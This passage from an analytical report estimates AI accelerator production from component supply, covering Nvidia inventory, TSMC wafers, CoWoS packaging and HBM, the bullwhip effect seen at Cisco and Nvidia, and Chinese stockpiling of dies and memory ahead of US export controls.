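Nvidia also makes other products, so Epoch AI attributes 70–80% of the inventory to data-centre GPUs, in line with their share of revenue. Accountants value inventory at production cost, so dividing that value by the production cost per chip, not the selling price, gives the number of chips. Applying a 75% share to the $3.8 billion of raw materials gives $2.85 billion, half of which is HBM. That is about $1.4 billion of memory, which would supply about 330,000 B300s at $15 a gigabyte.

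The 70% figure for work in process is based on how long chips spend at each stage. A logic die waits one to four weeks for testing and cutting, then spends about eight weeks in packaging, assembly and final tests, so more than two-thirds of unfinished chips should already have entered packaging at any moment. For finished goods, the model separates out the H200s that Nvidia probably meant for China and assigns them to the earlier quarters in which Nvidia made them.

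Epoch AI assumes that finished goods and nearly finished chips will be sold within about a quarter, which is reasonable for a company with more orders than chips. If Nvidia were instead holding the HBM as insurance against a shortage, the estimate of how much memory it had taken from the market would still be right, but a forecast of 330,000 more B300s in the following quarter would be wrong.

Nvidia's fiscal year ends almost four weeks after the calendar year, so some of the components counted in late 2025 belong to January 2026. Google and Amazon have no comparable stock on their books because their manufacturing partners hold the unfinished chips. Epoch AI estimates early-2026 volumes for Google and Amazon from earlier trends and Broadcom's revenue forecast, and thinks it probably understates the two companies' use of components.

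### How much of each component exists

To tell whether a component is scarce, an analyst also needs to know the total supply. TSMC, which makes most advanced logic wafers, publishes the share of its wafer revenue that comes from each generation of its technology. Epoch AI divides that revenue by an estimated price per wafer. In the last quarter of 2025, TSMC earned $8.01 billion from 3-nanometre wafers, which at $20,000 each is about 400,000 wafers. Its 5-nanometre family, which includes the 4-nanometre process used for Blackwell, brought in $10.08 billion, or 576,000 wafers at $17,500 each. Dividing the total by TSMC's 90% market share gives a world supply of about 1.08 million wafers.

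Epoch AI compared its 3-nanometre counts with those of SemiAnalysis. The table shows TSMC's wafers in thousands.

| Quarter of 2025 | Epoch AI | SemiAnalysis | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 244 | 215 | 13% |
| Second | 302 | 285 | 6% |
| Third | 332 | 300 | 11% |
| Fourth | 400 | 385 | 4% |

Epoch AI's count is higher every time, which suggests that its wafer price is too low. If SemiAnalysis is right, TSMC's average 3-nanometre price was between $20,800 and $22,700, while Epoch AI's range is $17,000 to $22,000. The difference changes AI's share of all advanced logic by only about 0.3 percentage points. But this comparison doesn't test the 5-nanometre count, which matters because Nvidia made both Hopper and Blackwell in the 5-nanometre family.

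TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI draws a straight line between outside estimates of CoWoS capacity at the end of each year: 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024, 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025 and 90,000 to 110,000 at the end of 2026. This gives a little over 1 million wafers for 2026. Investors cited by TrendForce (2026) expected about 1.3 million units, presumably wafers. That difference in packaging capacity alone would raise a forecast of accelerator output by about a quarter.

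Epoch AI estimates the size of the HBM market from suppliers' revenue and market shares. If a supplier sells $5 billion of HBM in a quarter and has 55% of the market, the market is worth about $9.1 billion that quarter. SK Hynix reports HBM's share of its DRAM revenue in some quarters, Micron gives occasional HBM figures, and the research firm Counterpoint estimates market shares. Epoch AI checks its quarterly results against the annual market totals Micron has published, $18 billion for 2024 and $35 billion for 2025. It estimates that the market was worth $11.2 billion in the last quarter of 2025.

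An analyst who has only a dollar total for all components can split it using typical cost shares. Epoch AI estimates that memory made up 63% of component spending on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025, with a range of 54–73% when every component's cost is pushed to its extreme. At that share, $10 billion of components would include $6.3 billion of HBM, enough for nearly 1.5 million B300s. Using this share for Nvidia's newer supply commitments would be risky, because memory prices have risen so much since then.

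Dividing use by supply gives the share of each component that goes into AI chips. In 2025, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used about 90% of the world's HBM by value, 87% of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity and 10% of advanced logic wafers. Nvidia alone used 69% of the HBM, 59% of the CoWoS capacity and 7% of the wafers. An earlier version of the calculation by Epoch AI, with a longer assumed lag for logic, gave the four companies more than 90% of both packaging and HBM and 12% of logic.

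Logic and packaging differ mainly in supply. A B200 takes up similar amounts of a logic wafer and a packaging wafer, but the world made about six times as many advanced logic wafers in 2025 as TSMC's CoWoS lines could handle.

Epoch AI puts whatever the four companies did not use into a category called "Other", which can contain other designers' chips, idle capacity, stockpiles held elsewhere in the supply chain, and errors in the model. Outsiders cannot separate these using the number alone.

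### Turning a quarter's packaging into compute

To forecast, an analyst reverses the packaging formula:

accelerators = packaging wafers × packages per wafer × packaging yield

H100-equivalents = accelerators × performance relative to an H100

TSMC had capacity for roughly 70,000 CoWoS wafers a month at the end of 2025, or 210,000 a quarter. If Nvidia gets the same 59% share it had over the year, it has about 124,000 wafers. Google, AMD and Amazon together get another 25%, which brings the four companies to the 84% they had in the last quarter of the year. This example leaves out any compute from the remaining 16%.

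In this example, all of Nvidia's wafers become Blackwell packages, each worth 2.5 H100-equivalents. The mix of B200s and B300s makes little difference here because both have about the same peak speed. The middle case is 16 packages per wafer, with 14 for a larger interposer and 18 for a smaller one. The yields are 65%, 80% and 95%, which are the ends and midpoint of Epoch AI's range.

The other designers' chips vary much more. Epoch AI estimates that Google received about 2.2 million TPUs in 2024, equal to roughly 730,000 H100s. Those chips used about 51,000 packaging wafers, so each wafer produced about 14 H100-equivalents, which is the low case. The high case is a wafer of H100s. SemiAnalysis describes the H100 package as an 814-square-millimetre die surrounded by six memory stacks. About 29 packages of that size fit on a wafer, leaving about 28 H100-equivalents after a few failures.

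| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's packaging wafers | 124,000 | 124,000 | 124,000 |
| Packages per wafer | 14 | 16 | 18 |
| Packaging yield | 65% | 80% | 95% |
| Nvidia accelerators | 1.13 million | 1.59 million | 2.12 million |
| Nvidia, in H100-equivalents | 2.8 million | 4.0 million | 5.3 million |
| Other designers' packaging wafers | 52,500 | 52,500 | 52,500 |
| H100-equivalents per wafer | 14 | 21 | 28 |
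| Other designers, in H100-equivalents | 0.7 million | 1.1 million | 1.5 million |
| **Total H100-equivalents** | **3.6 million** | **5.1 million** | **6.8 million** |

The accelerators would go on sale about eight weeks after packaging begins, so most of this compute would reach buyers in the following quarter, not counting any delay in installing it.

The low case is probably too pessimistic for late 2025. Epoch AI says that Nvidia's packaging process had serious yield problems in 2024 and improved through 2025, though its yields were still below the 95–99% of the older version of CoWoS. Nvidia's 2024 figures give a rough check on the packages per wafer. The company sold about 3.8 million AI chips and used an estimated 187,000 packaging wafers, or about 20 chips per wafer. That falls between the 13 good Blackwells in the middle case and the 28 H100s, as expected for a year when Nvidia was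 starting to switch from Hopper to Blackwell. Some of those wafers went into chips sold in 2025, so the true number of chips per wafer is somewhat higher.

However, Epoch AI works out Nvidia's 59% share of packaging partly from Nvidia's revenue, so using that share to predict Nvidia's chips partly reproduces the original sales figures. A real forecast needs the allocation from another source, such as interviews with suppliers or banks' estimates of who has booked TSMC's lines. Those estimates can differ a lot. JP Morgan put the packaging wafers used for Broadcom's customers in 2025 at 96,000, while Epoch AI's figure for Google is 81,000. JP Morgan's number may include chips for companies such as Meta, which could explain part of the gap.

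### The scarcest component sets the limit

Since the scarcest component limits output, an analyst works out how many accelerators each component would allow and takes the smallest number:

- From packaging: packaging wafers × packages per wafer × packaging yield
- From HBM: gigabytes available ÷ gigabytes per accelerator × packaging yield
- From logic: logic wafers × dies per wafer × die yield ÷ dies per accelerator × packaging yield

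Suppose the entire supply from the end of 2025 went into a single model of Nvidia chip. That supply includes 210,000 packaging wafers and $11.2 billion of HBM, which is about 750 million gigabytes at $15 a gigabyte. For logic, the example uses TSMC's 576,000 wafers from the 5-nanometre family, and it assumes the middle-case yields.

| Accelerators each component would allow | If all were B200s (192 GB) | If all were B300s (288 GB) |
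|---|---|---|
| Packaging | 2.7 million | 2.7 million |
| HBM | 3.1 million | 2.1 million |
| Logic | 8.6 million | 8.6 million |
| **Limit** | **2.7 million (packaging)** | **2.1 million (HBM)** |

The scarcest component depends on which chip Nvidia makes. Switching from the B200 to the B300 moves the limit from packaging to HBM, even with the same factories. Packaging yield doesn't affect which component is scarcest because it multiplies all three numbers by the same amount. The price of HBM could, but the scarcest component stays the same across Epoch AI's range of $14 to $17 per gigabyte.

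This is close to what happened in 2025. The four companies used 99% of TSMC's packaging capacity in the first quarter, when Nvidia was selling mostly B200s and older chips, and 84% in the last quarter, when it was selling mostly B300s. By then they were using 97% of the HBM. An analyst who kept counting packaging wafers through that period would have started to overestimate Nvidia's output. The high case in the previous example has the same problem. Nvidia would need about $9 billion of HBM to make 2.1 million GPUs if four-fifths of them were B300s. The other designers were using more than $2 billion a quarter, so together they would take up the whole HBM market.

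The logic row gives a theoretical ceiling, because phone and computer makers need those wafers too. But AI companies can get a larger share by paying more, which is why Epoch AI calls logic a softer constraint in 2024 and 2025. They have less room to do this with newer chips made on the 3-nanometre process. TrendForce expected AI to take 36% of 3-nanometre capacity in 2026, and the more AI already uses, the fewer wafers are left to buy from others.

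### Which assumptions matter most

In the worked quarter, changing one input at a time and keeping the others at their middle values shows how much each contributes to the uncertainty. Going from the low to the high value changes the total by 1.5 million H100-equivalents for packaging yield, 1 million for packages per wafer, and about 0.7 million for the mix of chips from the other designers. Varying TSMC's capacity from 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month also changes the total by about 0.7 million.

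It would be unusual for every input to be at its worst value at once. Epoch AI deals with this by simulation. It draws a random value for each uncertain input, such as a yield or a price, from the range it considers plausible, runs the whole calculation, and repeats this 10,000 times. The middle result is the estimate, and the range that leaves out the lowest and highest 5% of results is the 90% interval. A short calculation gives a similar idea for the worked quarter. If the four errors are independent, their half-ranges combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

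√(0.74² + 0.50² + 0.37² + 0.36²) ≈ 1.0 million

The estimate is then about 5.1 million, give or take 1 million, instead of the 3.6 to 6.8 million in the table. The narrower range is justified only if the errors are independent. An error in the assumed interposer size, for example, would affect every Blackwell GPU in every quarter, so adding more quarters would not average it out.

Most of the intervals for the sales estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* have a high end about twice the low end. Errors in the sales estimates carry through to the component estimates, which have further errors from the conversion and from inventory. Annual totals are more reliable than quarterly ones, because mistakes about lags and inventory timing mostly move components from one quarter to the next.

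Simulation can't account for a mistake in the evidence it uses. You and colleagues estimated that Amazon had deployed about 2.5 million of its Trainium2 accelerators by the end of 2025 (plausible range 2 to 3 million), based mainly on the size of two large data centres that Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic. In March 2026 Epoch AI cut the estimate to about 1.4 million, well below that range, after accounting for volumes that Amazon had disclosed.

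Morgan Stanley had come closer in early 2025 with a forecast based on packaging wafers. It expected Amazon to produce 1.1 to 1.4 million Trainium2 chips that year, which looked too low to You and colleagues. Epoch AI's revised figures for 2025 total about 1.09 million, just below that range. In this one case, the estimate from components was more accurate than the estimate from data centres.

Errors in the assumed chip mix can greatly change the compute estimate while barely changing the estimated number of chips. In January 2026, Epoch AI revised its assumptions about how quickly Broadcom switches production to new TPU generations, along with its estimate of Broadcom's margins. These revisions raised its estimate of the number of TPUs by 5% and of their combined compute by 36%.

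Converting to H100-equivalents adds another error, which none of these ranges include. Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training models, which is usually limited by calculation speed. Using a measure that also accounts for memory and the connections between chips, Epoch AI found that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while compute in H100-equivalents grew 2.6 times.

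## Why do buyers order more than they need when supply is short?

Estimating the number of accelerators from component orders gives a sound forecast only if buyers intend to use what they order. In a shortage, many order more than they intend to use. Even a company that wants only to meet its own needs, not to leave rivals short, can have good reason to order far more than it will use.

### The bullwhip effect

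Orders usually swing more than the sales behind them, and the swings grow at each step away from the final customer. Procter & Gamble saw this with Pampers nappies and called it the bullwhip effect. Babies use nappies at a steady rate, but distributors' orders varied a good deal, and the company's own orders for materials varied even more. Compute forecasters mostly work with records from the end of the supply chain farthest from the customer. An AI company's demand reaches a memory maker only after passing through a cloud company, often a server maker, and Nvidia.

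Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997) showed in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* that orders can vary more than sales even when managers act sensibly, whereas earlier research had blamed managers' mistakes. In their model, orders match sales exactly if nobody uses past sales to forecast, supply is unlimited with a fixed lead time, placing an order has no fixed cost, and the price never changes. Dropping any one of these conditions gives one of the four causes of the extra variation.

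The first reason is that buyers forecast from past sales. Suppose a cloud company installs 100 accelerators a month and likes to have three months' worth in stock or on order. One month it installs 120 and expects the higher rate to last. It orders 120 to replace what it used, plus 60 to raise its target from 300 to 360. Its use has risen by 20%, but its order has risen by 80%. If the supplier expects orders to stay at 180 and follows the same rule, it orders parts for 420. Longer lead times make this worse because buyers need more on order to cover the wait. If half of any surge in sales carries over to the next period, the formula in Lee and colleagues' paper gives a variance of orders 1.75 times that of sales when delivery is immediate, and 2.9 times when it takes four periods.

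Buyers also batch their orders, because each order costs money to process or because salespeople have quarterly targets. Some manufacturers received more than 70% of a month's orders in its last week. When prices change, buyers stock up while goods are cheap and then stop ordering until the stock runs down.

The fourth cause is shortage gaming, in which buyers inflate their orders because they expect the supplier to ration. It matters most for compute forecasts. Batching and early buying mostly change when orders arrive, so their effects tend to cancel out over a year or two. Shortage gaming adds orders for goods that buyers don't intend to keep, during an upswing when the totals already look high. Lee and colleagues conclude that the order data then have "little or even negative informational value" to the manufacturer.

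### How rationing inflates an order book

Suppose a supplier has 100 units and shares them in proportion to orders. Buyers A and B each need 60.

| A orders | B orders | Order book | A receives | B receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 120 | 50 | 50 |
| 90 | 60 | 150 | 60 | 40 |
| 90 | 135 | 225 | 40 | 60 |
| 120 | 120 | 240 | 50 | 50 |

Suppose buyers A and B each need 60 units, and a supplier with only 100 divides them in proportion to orders. If both order what they need, each gets 50. If A orders 90 instead, it gets all 60 units it needs and B gets 40. B can reverse this by ordering 135, and A would then have to order more than 200 to get 60 again. If both settle on 120, each still gets 50, but total orders have doubled from 120 to 240. Orders now exceed supply by 140 units, although 20 more units would meet both buyers' needs.

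Now suppose output rises to 130, so the supplier can offer each buyer 65 units. Each takes the 60 it needs and cancels the rest of its order. The order book falls from 240 to 120 although neither buyer's needs have changed, and the supplier has 10 units left over. If it had built a factory to make 240, half of it would stand idle. If firm contracts prevent the buyers from cancelling, the supplier eventually delivers all 240 units, and each buyer has a stockpile of 60 that it doesn't need.

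In this example, orders can grow without limit because everyone knows that supply will be short. In Lee and colleagues' model, buyers have to order before they know how much the supplier will make. A buyer with a dependable supplier would order enough to cover demand with probability *p* / (*p* + *h*), where *p* is the cost of being one unit short and *h* is the cost of having one unit too many. If being a unit short costs nine times as much as having a surplus unit, the buyer covers demand 90% of the time. Lee and colleagues prove that buyers order more than this when the supplier may have to ration. The chance that supply turns out to be ample, leaving them with a surplus, keeps their orders finite unless they can cancel for free.

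*The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains* (1997), which the same researchers wrote for managers, describes several cases. During DRAM shortages in the 1980s, computer makers placed the same order with several suppliers, bought from whichever delivered first and cancelled the others. When Hewlett-Packard rationed its LaserJet III printer, its managers couldn't tell real orders from phantom ones, and many resellers cancelled once the rationing ended. Over-ordering can also inflate reported sales. Distributors who feared another shortage of Motorola phones bought far too many in late 1994. Motorola announced record quarterly earnings in January 1995, and its shares fell almost 10% once investors learned how much stock the dealers were holding.

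These are anecdotes, probably chosen because they were striking. *Ration Gaming and the Bullwhip Effect* measures the behaviour in records of 3,251 products at 73 stores over 1,370 days. When supplies ran short, stores rushed to build private stocks, which raised measures of the bullwhip effect by a fairly modest 6–19%. Shop goods are a poor guide to the size of the effect in chips, because chip shortages can last for years and a buyer who runs out can lose much more.

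### Cisco in 2001

Cisco makes the routers and switches that direct internet traffic. In 2000 it struggled to get enough parts, and customers waited 8 to 12 weeks for some products. To shorten the wait, it signed longer purchase commitments and helped suppliers finance their stock. Cisco's *Form 10-Q for the Quarter Ended January 27, 2001* (2001) shows that its inventory doubled in six months, from $1.23 billion to $2.53 billion. Raw materials rose from $145 million to $941 million, while finished goods rose only 23%. Quarterly sales were 55% higher than a year earlier but just 3.5% higher than in the previous quarter.

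An analyst who took these purchases as a forecast would have expected rapid growth. Cisco's managers already expected sales in the next quarter to be flat or down by up to 5%, according to Computerworld's *Cisco misses earnings forecast*. In April, Cisco (2001) announced that sales would fall by about 30%. It took a $2.25 billion charge for excess inventory, which covered purchase commitments as well as goods already in its warehouses.

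Cisco blamed a sudden drop in demand, after a year in which demand kept exceeding its expectations. Techdirt's *Cisco's $2 Billion Mistake* (2002) put more of the blame on Cisco's several suppliers, which magnified demand at each stage. Inflated orders from Cisco's own customers may also have contributed. By early 2001 waits had fallen to four or five weeks, so customers who had ordered extra because of the long waits no longer had a reason to.

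There was a warning in public data, though not in the commitments themselves. In CNN Money's *Cisco inferno hits techs* (2001), Lehman Brothers analyst Dan Niles pointed out that Cisco's inventory had grown by 59% in the quarter to October 2000, while its revenue had grown by 14%. He expected the problem to get worse for Cisco's chip suppliers.

### Nvidia in 2022

Nvidia made a similar mistake twenty years later. Its supply commitments rose from $2.54 billion in January 2021 to $9.00 billion in January 2022. In its *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2022 Results*, Nvidia attributed the increase to longer lead times. The commitments reached $9.59 billion in May 2022, and revenue from gaming chips fell by 44% in the following quarter.

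Nvidia took a $1.22 billion inventory charge in the second quarter of fiscal 2023. About $650 million of it covered purchase obligations beyond what the company now expected to need, and penalties for cancelling orders or leaving reserved capacity unused, according to Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2023 Results*. Colette Kress, the finance chief, blamed "long-term purchase commitments we made during a time of severe component shortages" in a statement published by TMCnet (2022). The charges for the full year came to $2.17 billion, mostly for Ampere gaming and data-centre chips, and particularly for chips Nvidia had expected to sell in China.

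The bullwhip effect made the drop steeper. Nvidia sells gaming chips mainly to partners, which were now holding too much stock, so it deliberately shipped them fewer chips while they sold the excess. Nvidia also couldn't tell how many of its earlier sales had depended on cryptocurrency miners.

By January 2023 the commitments had fallen to $4.92 billion, according to Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2023 Results*. The AI boom was about to begin, so this time a forecast based on the commitments would have been too low.

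| End of January | Supply commitments | Revenue over the next twelve months |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $2.54 billion | $26.9 billion, up 61% |
| 2022 | $9.00 billion | $27.0 billion, unchanged |
| 2023 | $4.92 billion | $60.9 billion, up 126% |

Nvidia's commitments were highest before a year in which its revenue did not grow, and revenue more than doubled after commitments had nearly halved. Three years are too few to show that commitments have no predictive value, and by April 2023 they had risen back to $7.27 billion, according to Nvidia's *Q1FY24 CFO Commentary*. But they followed Nvidia's expectations and the length of its suppliers' queues, and neither was much help in predicting when demand would change direction.

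Over the year, Nvidia charged $1.13 billion for purchase obligations it did not expect to need, about 12% of the May peak in commitments. So most of the goods and capacity it had committed to buy did have a use. An analyst would have been wrong to treat the rise in commitments as growth or to dismiss the whole amount as phantom demand.

### Stockpiling memory in 2025 and 2026

Computer makers such as Asus and MSI were "aggressively" stockpiling memory chips in late 2025, according to a report in the Taiwanese newspaper DigiTimes cited in *System builders are panic-buying memory* (Maruccia, 2025). SK Hynix had already sold its entire memory output through late 2026. Companies that normally bought memory on contract turned to the spot market, where prices change from day to day, and their purchases pushed prices up further.

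Little of that memory was going into AI accelerators, but stockpiling it still affects a compute forecast, because memory makers divide a limited number of wafers between ordinary DRAM and HBM. A stockpile of laptop memory uses wafers that could have become HBM. It also makes AI demand look stronger if an analyst reads all DRAM orders as a sign of that demand.

In February 2026, La Opinión's *¿Burbuja de pedidos en RAM?* relayed a Nikkei Asia report that the memory makers Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron were asking customers who the end user was, how much they really needed, and whether the demand was genuine. An executive in the GPU and server business acknowledged that some buyers order more than they need during shortages.

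These checks should catch a distributor that can't name a customer, or two distributors bidding for the same project. They are weaker against a real customer who places the same order with Samsung and Micron, because it can answer both companies' questions about its data centre truthfully, and neither would see the duplicate unless they shared order information. Lee and colleagues suggest rationing by past purchases instead of current orders. In the example with two buyers, if both bought the same amount last year, each would get 50 units however many it ordered, so neither would gain by exaggerating. But a fast-growing AI company would get too little, since its past purchases understate its needs.

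During the Covid-19 pandemic, according to *Memory Mania* (Patel, Wang and Xie, 2026), buyers placed years' worth of memory orders and widely ordered two or three times over, and suppliers struggled to tell real demand from panic. Earlier memory booms have tended to peak within one or two years. After the boom of 1993–94, new factories opened at about the same time and prices fell by more than 60%. Patel and colleagues nevertheless expect the present boom to be larger and longer, because AI needs so much memory and suppliers can no longer raise output as easily by shrinking memory cells.

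Willy Shih, a Harvard Business School professor who has followed the industry since the 1980s, disagrees. He told Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street thinks memory is AI's golden ticket*, that he expects the "same cycle, except bigger amplitude". Until supply catches up, an order book full of duplicates looks much like one full of real demand. The difference will probably show when the memory makers' new factories reach volume production, which Roytburg puts in late 2027 or 2028. If many current orders are phantom, cancellations should rise around then, as they do in the example when output reaches 130.

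### Did cloud companies buy GPUs too early?

When Nvidia was selling H100s and preparing their successors, David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia argued that the largest cloud companies, or hyperscalers, were buying too soon because they feared falling behind. In *The AI Supply Chain Tug of War*, he wrote that a hyperscaler would sensibly put up the building and install GPUs only once customers needed them. But hyperscalers were competing for supply and stockpiling GPUs, Cahn wrote, which meant spending money early and losing more as the chips depreciated. They were also promising to buy years of output from makers of generators and cooling systems, who hesitated to expand because they found the size of the orders hard to believe. Cahn called the arrangement fragile because demand would fall steeply along the whole supply chain if the big companies lost confidence.

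Buyers' planned spending rose steeply again in 2026, and in November the queue for new B300s was still months long. If the early purchases had created a large surplus, the same companies could have used it up before ordering more. The purchases look more like pull-forward than excess, because later demand absorbed them. A company that waited would have got faster chips but had less computing power to sell in the meantime.

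This does not settle Cahn's argument. More orders cannot show that earlier ones were justified, because the same fear may have driven both. Demand from customers who pay for the computing power would be better evidence, and there is some, such as the contracted future revenue that Microsoft reports. But Cahn noted that cloud companies were the largest source of funding for the leading AI labs, which are among their biggest customers. To the extent that labs pay with money their suppliers invested in them, their contracts are weaker evidence of outside demand. Cahn's warning about what would happen if the hyperscalers cut back remains untested.

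### Are today's orders firmer?

A common objection is that comparisons with 2001 are out of date, because buyers now sign contracts for several years and pay deposits, so they gain less from ordering goods they don't want. Lee and colleagues' work supports this reasoning, since it lists generous cancellation terms and free returns among the causes of gaming and recommends contracts that limit buyers' freedom to change their minds. A customer who has paid a deposit to one memory maker is less likely to place the same order with the other two. Phantom orders are probably rarer among the largest AI buyers today than they were among HP's resellers, but this reasoning doesn't extend to smaller companies that buy on the spot market.

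Cisco was hurt by its own purchase commitments as well as by customers who cancelled. Those commitments determined who would pay when its demand forecast proved wrong, but did not make the forecast more accurate. Nvidia was in the same position in 2022.

Commitments can also be less firm than they look. Cisco's 2001 annual report shows that the company set aside $329 million for commitments and then settled them for about $200 million. Nvidia (2023) disclosed that some of its agreements with manufacturers let it cancel, reschedule or adjust what it had asked for. A supplier that hopes to keep a large customer has good reason to renegotiate.

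The sums at risk are also much bigger than in 2022. Nvidia's commitments equalled a little more than three months of revenue in January 2022 and more than nine months in October 2026, partly because it now signs memory contracts for several years. If 12% of the $390 billion in commitments proved unnecessary, as happened with the 2022 peak, Nvidia would have agreed to buy about $47 billion of goods and capacity it could not use.

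Firm orders therefore improve a forecast of chips made more than a forecast of chips running. When a buyer cannot cancel, the factory is more likely to produce the chips and the supplier to record the sale. But a buyer that orders in 2026 is guessing whether it will have the customers, or even the grid connection, to use them by 2028.

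## What did stockpiling ahead of export controls do to the figures?

Buyers who expect an export ban have to take delivery before it begins, so suppliers fill their extra orders and the goods go into storage, whereas buyers who over-order for fear of a shortage can often cancel later. The best-documented cases of stockpiling before a ban are Chinese. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of powerful accelerators and the machines that make advanced chips, and in December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese companies usually knew roughly which restrictions were coming and bought ahead.

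Most of the evidence concerns Huawei, whose Ascend accelerators are the leading Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. Its main chip in 2025, the Ascend 910C, contains two logic dies of the type used in the older 910B, which has one.

### What Chinese companies stored

A US blacklisting cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020, but Huawei kept obtaining TSMC dies through shell companies. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, published in March 2025 by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites government officials' figure of more than 2 million dies but gives no method for the count. IFP's *The H20 Problem* also gives more than 2 million, quite possibly from the same officials. Six months after the CSIS report, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) put the number above 2.9 million in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis. GuruFocus' *Huawei's AI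 Chip Secret* relays a teardown of the 910C that found TSMC dies and HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix, which shows that the stock existed but not how big it was.

The stockpile of 2.9 million dies was large compared with what China could make. According to CSIS, SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, produced about 20,000 suitable wafers a month in early 2025 and got roughly 16 fully working Ascend dies from each. At that rate, SMIC would need about nine months to make 2.9 million dies, even if it used all of those wafers for Ascend and none for Huawei's phones.

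The HBM stockpile matters most for forecasting. Bloomberg reported the US plan to restrict HBM in August 2024. That same month, Asia Business Daily's *Huawei, Baidu and Other Chinese Companies Stockpile Samsung Electronics HBM* described buyers ranging from satellite manufacturers to Tencent, and quoted a source who thought the quantity difficult to estimate. The US government published the rule on 2 December and required full compliance from 31 December. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China between those dates, out of a total of 11.4 million it supplied directly. Including other suppliers and routes, they estimate a total of 13 million.

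AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* values the 7 million stacks at more than $1 billion, but it takes the quantity from earlier reports, so it is not an independent count. As a rougher check, industry sources told CSIS that Huawei had stored enough HBM, mostly from Samsung, for at least a year of planned production.

For chipmaking equipment, the evidence of stockpiling comes from spending and factory capacity, because outsiders can't count the machines in storage. Two Chinese chipmakers, SiEn and Pensun, bought American etching, deposition and inspection tools while the rules still allowed it, and never used some of them. One of CSIS's sources called the strategy "buy everything you can, while you can". SMIC, which could not legally buy the same tools for its most advanced factory, agreed to take them over in late 2024 and completed the deal in early 2025. It then expected to raise its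 output of 7-nanometre wafers from 20,000 a month to 50,000 by the end of that year.

Chinese factories also had time to stock up because governments did not adopt controls together. When the US adds a control, Japan and the Netherlands often follow six months later or not at all, so Chinese factories rush to order Japanese and Dutch machines. Patel and colleagues report that CXMT, China's main DRAM maker, stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024 because it expected to be put on the US blacklist, though the US had not listed it as of September 2025.

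### How long does a stock last?

A country with parts in storage can build more chips than its new supply of parts allows. The limit is the scarcest component, as before, but now the analyst adds what is in the warehouse:

maximum output = smallest, across all parts, of (stored parts + new supply) × packaging yield ÷ parts per chip

Leaving out stockpiled parts can cause a large error. The US Commerce Department estimated that Huawei would make just 200,000 Ascends in 2025. *Data on AI Chip Sales* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) compared that figure with other analysts' estimates and settled on about 800,000, made up of 200,000 910Bs and 600,000 910Cs. It suggests that the Commerce Department may have counted only chips built entirely from Chinese parts. If so, both figures could be right, and about three-quarters of Huawei's output that year contained imported parts.

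The same formula can estimate when the stock runs out. A 910C needs eight stacks of HBM, so 13 million stacks are enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs, the figure Patel and colleagues give. That figure counts packages started, some of which fail. CSIS's sources say about 75% survived packaging, and AI Frontiers assumes 70%. The table uses SemiAnalysis' production figures, which are about 450,000 910Bs and 50,000 910Cs in 2024, and 152,000 910Bs and 653,000 910Cs in 2025. I assume that a 910B needs four stacks and that production continues in 2026 at the 2025 rate.

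| Millions of HBM stacks | No packaging losses | 75% survive | 70% survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's total purchases | 13.0 | 13.0 | 13.0 |
| Used in 2024 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| Used in 2025 | 5.8 | 7.8 | 8.3 |
| Left at the end of 2025 | 5.0 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Months left at the 2025 rate | 10 | 3.5 | 2 |
| **Stock runs out** | **around early November 2026** | **mid-April 2026** | **early March 2026** |

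Packaging yield alone shifts by eight months the estimated date when the foreign memory ran out. The true date was probably earlier than the table shows, because Chinese companies other than Huawei also made accelerators with HBM. Patel and colleagues expected the foreign memory to run out by the end of 2025.

Dies were less of a problem. At a 75% packaging yield, the same production would have used about 2.7 million dies by the end of 2025. The 2.9 million from TSMC would have been enough on their own, and SMIC was making more.

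For 2026, then, the forecast depended on new HBM. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, and concluded that without more foreign memory Huawei could not build even 1 million Ascends that year. AI Frontiers was more optimistic about Chinese output, with a guess of 7 million "dies", enough for about 600,000 accelerators. (The arithmetic works only if these are whole stacks.)

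#### What happened in 2026

The memory did run short. The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* reported that by September, Chinese chipmakers were relying increasingly on grey-market HBM, which typically cost several times what buyers elsewhere paid. The price of a 910C board had risen from about 90,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 110,000. In November, Stan's *HBM smuggling* (2026) relayed a report that Huawei was telling some customers to find their own memory.

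But production seems to have grown. UDN's *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增*, which cites the Wall Street Journal, put Huawei's expected 2026 shipments at about 1.5 million AI chips, twice the 2025 number and at least 50% above the ceiling SemiAnalysis had set. That is a mid-year expectation, and Huawei may well miss it, since it asks customers to bring their own memory.

The gap could be explained by continued smuggling, which SemiAnalysis had assumed would not occur, or by Huawei's newer Ascend 950 chips, which it began shipping with what it describes as its own HBM. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, notes that Huawei has not named the manufacturer and that no Chinese company yet makes HBM in volume, so outsiders cannot tell how much of Huawei's HBM is new supply.

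The remaining explanation is that the chips are different. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports that Huawei expects revenue to grow 60%, from $7.5 billion to $12 billion, while the number of chips doubles. Average revenue per chip would therefore fall by a fifth even though Huawei was raising prices, which suggests a shift towards cheaper models. The 950PR, which makes up about half of the planned total, sold for about 80,000 yuan in September, well below the price of a 910C. Doubling the number of chips may therefore not double the compute, and the figure of eight stacks per chip may no longer be right.

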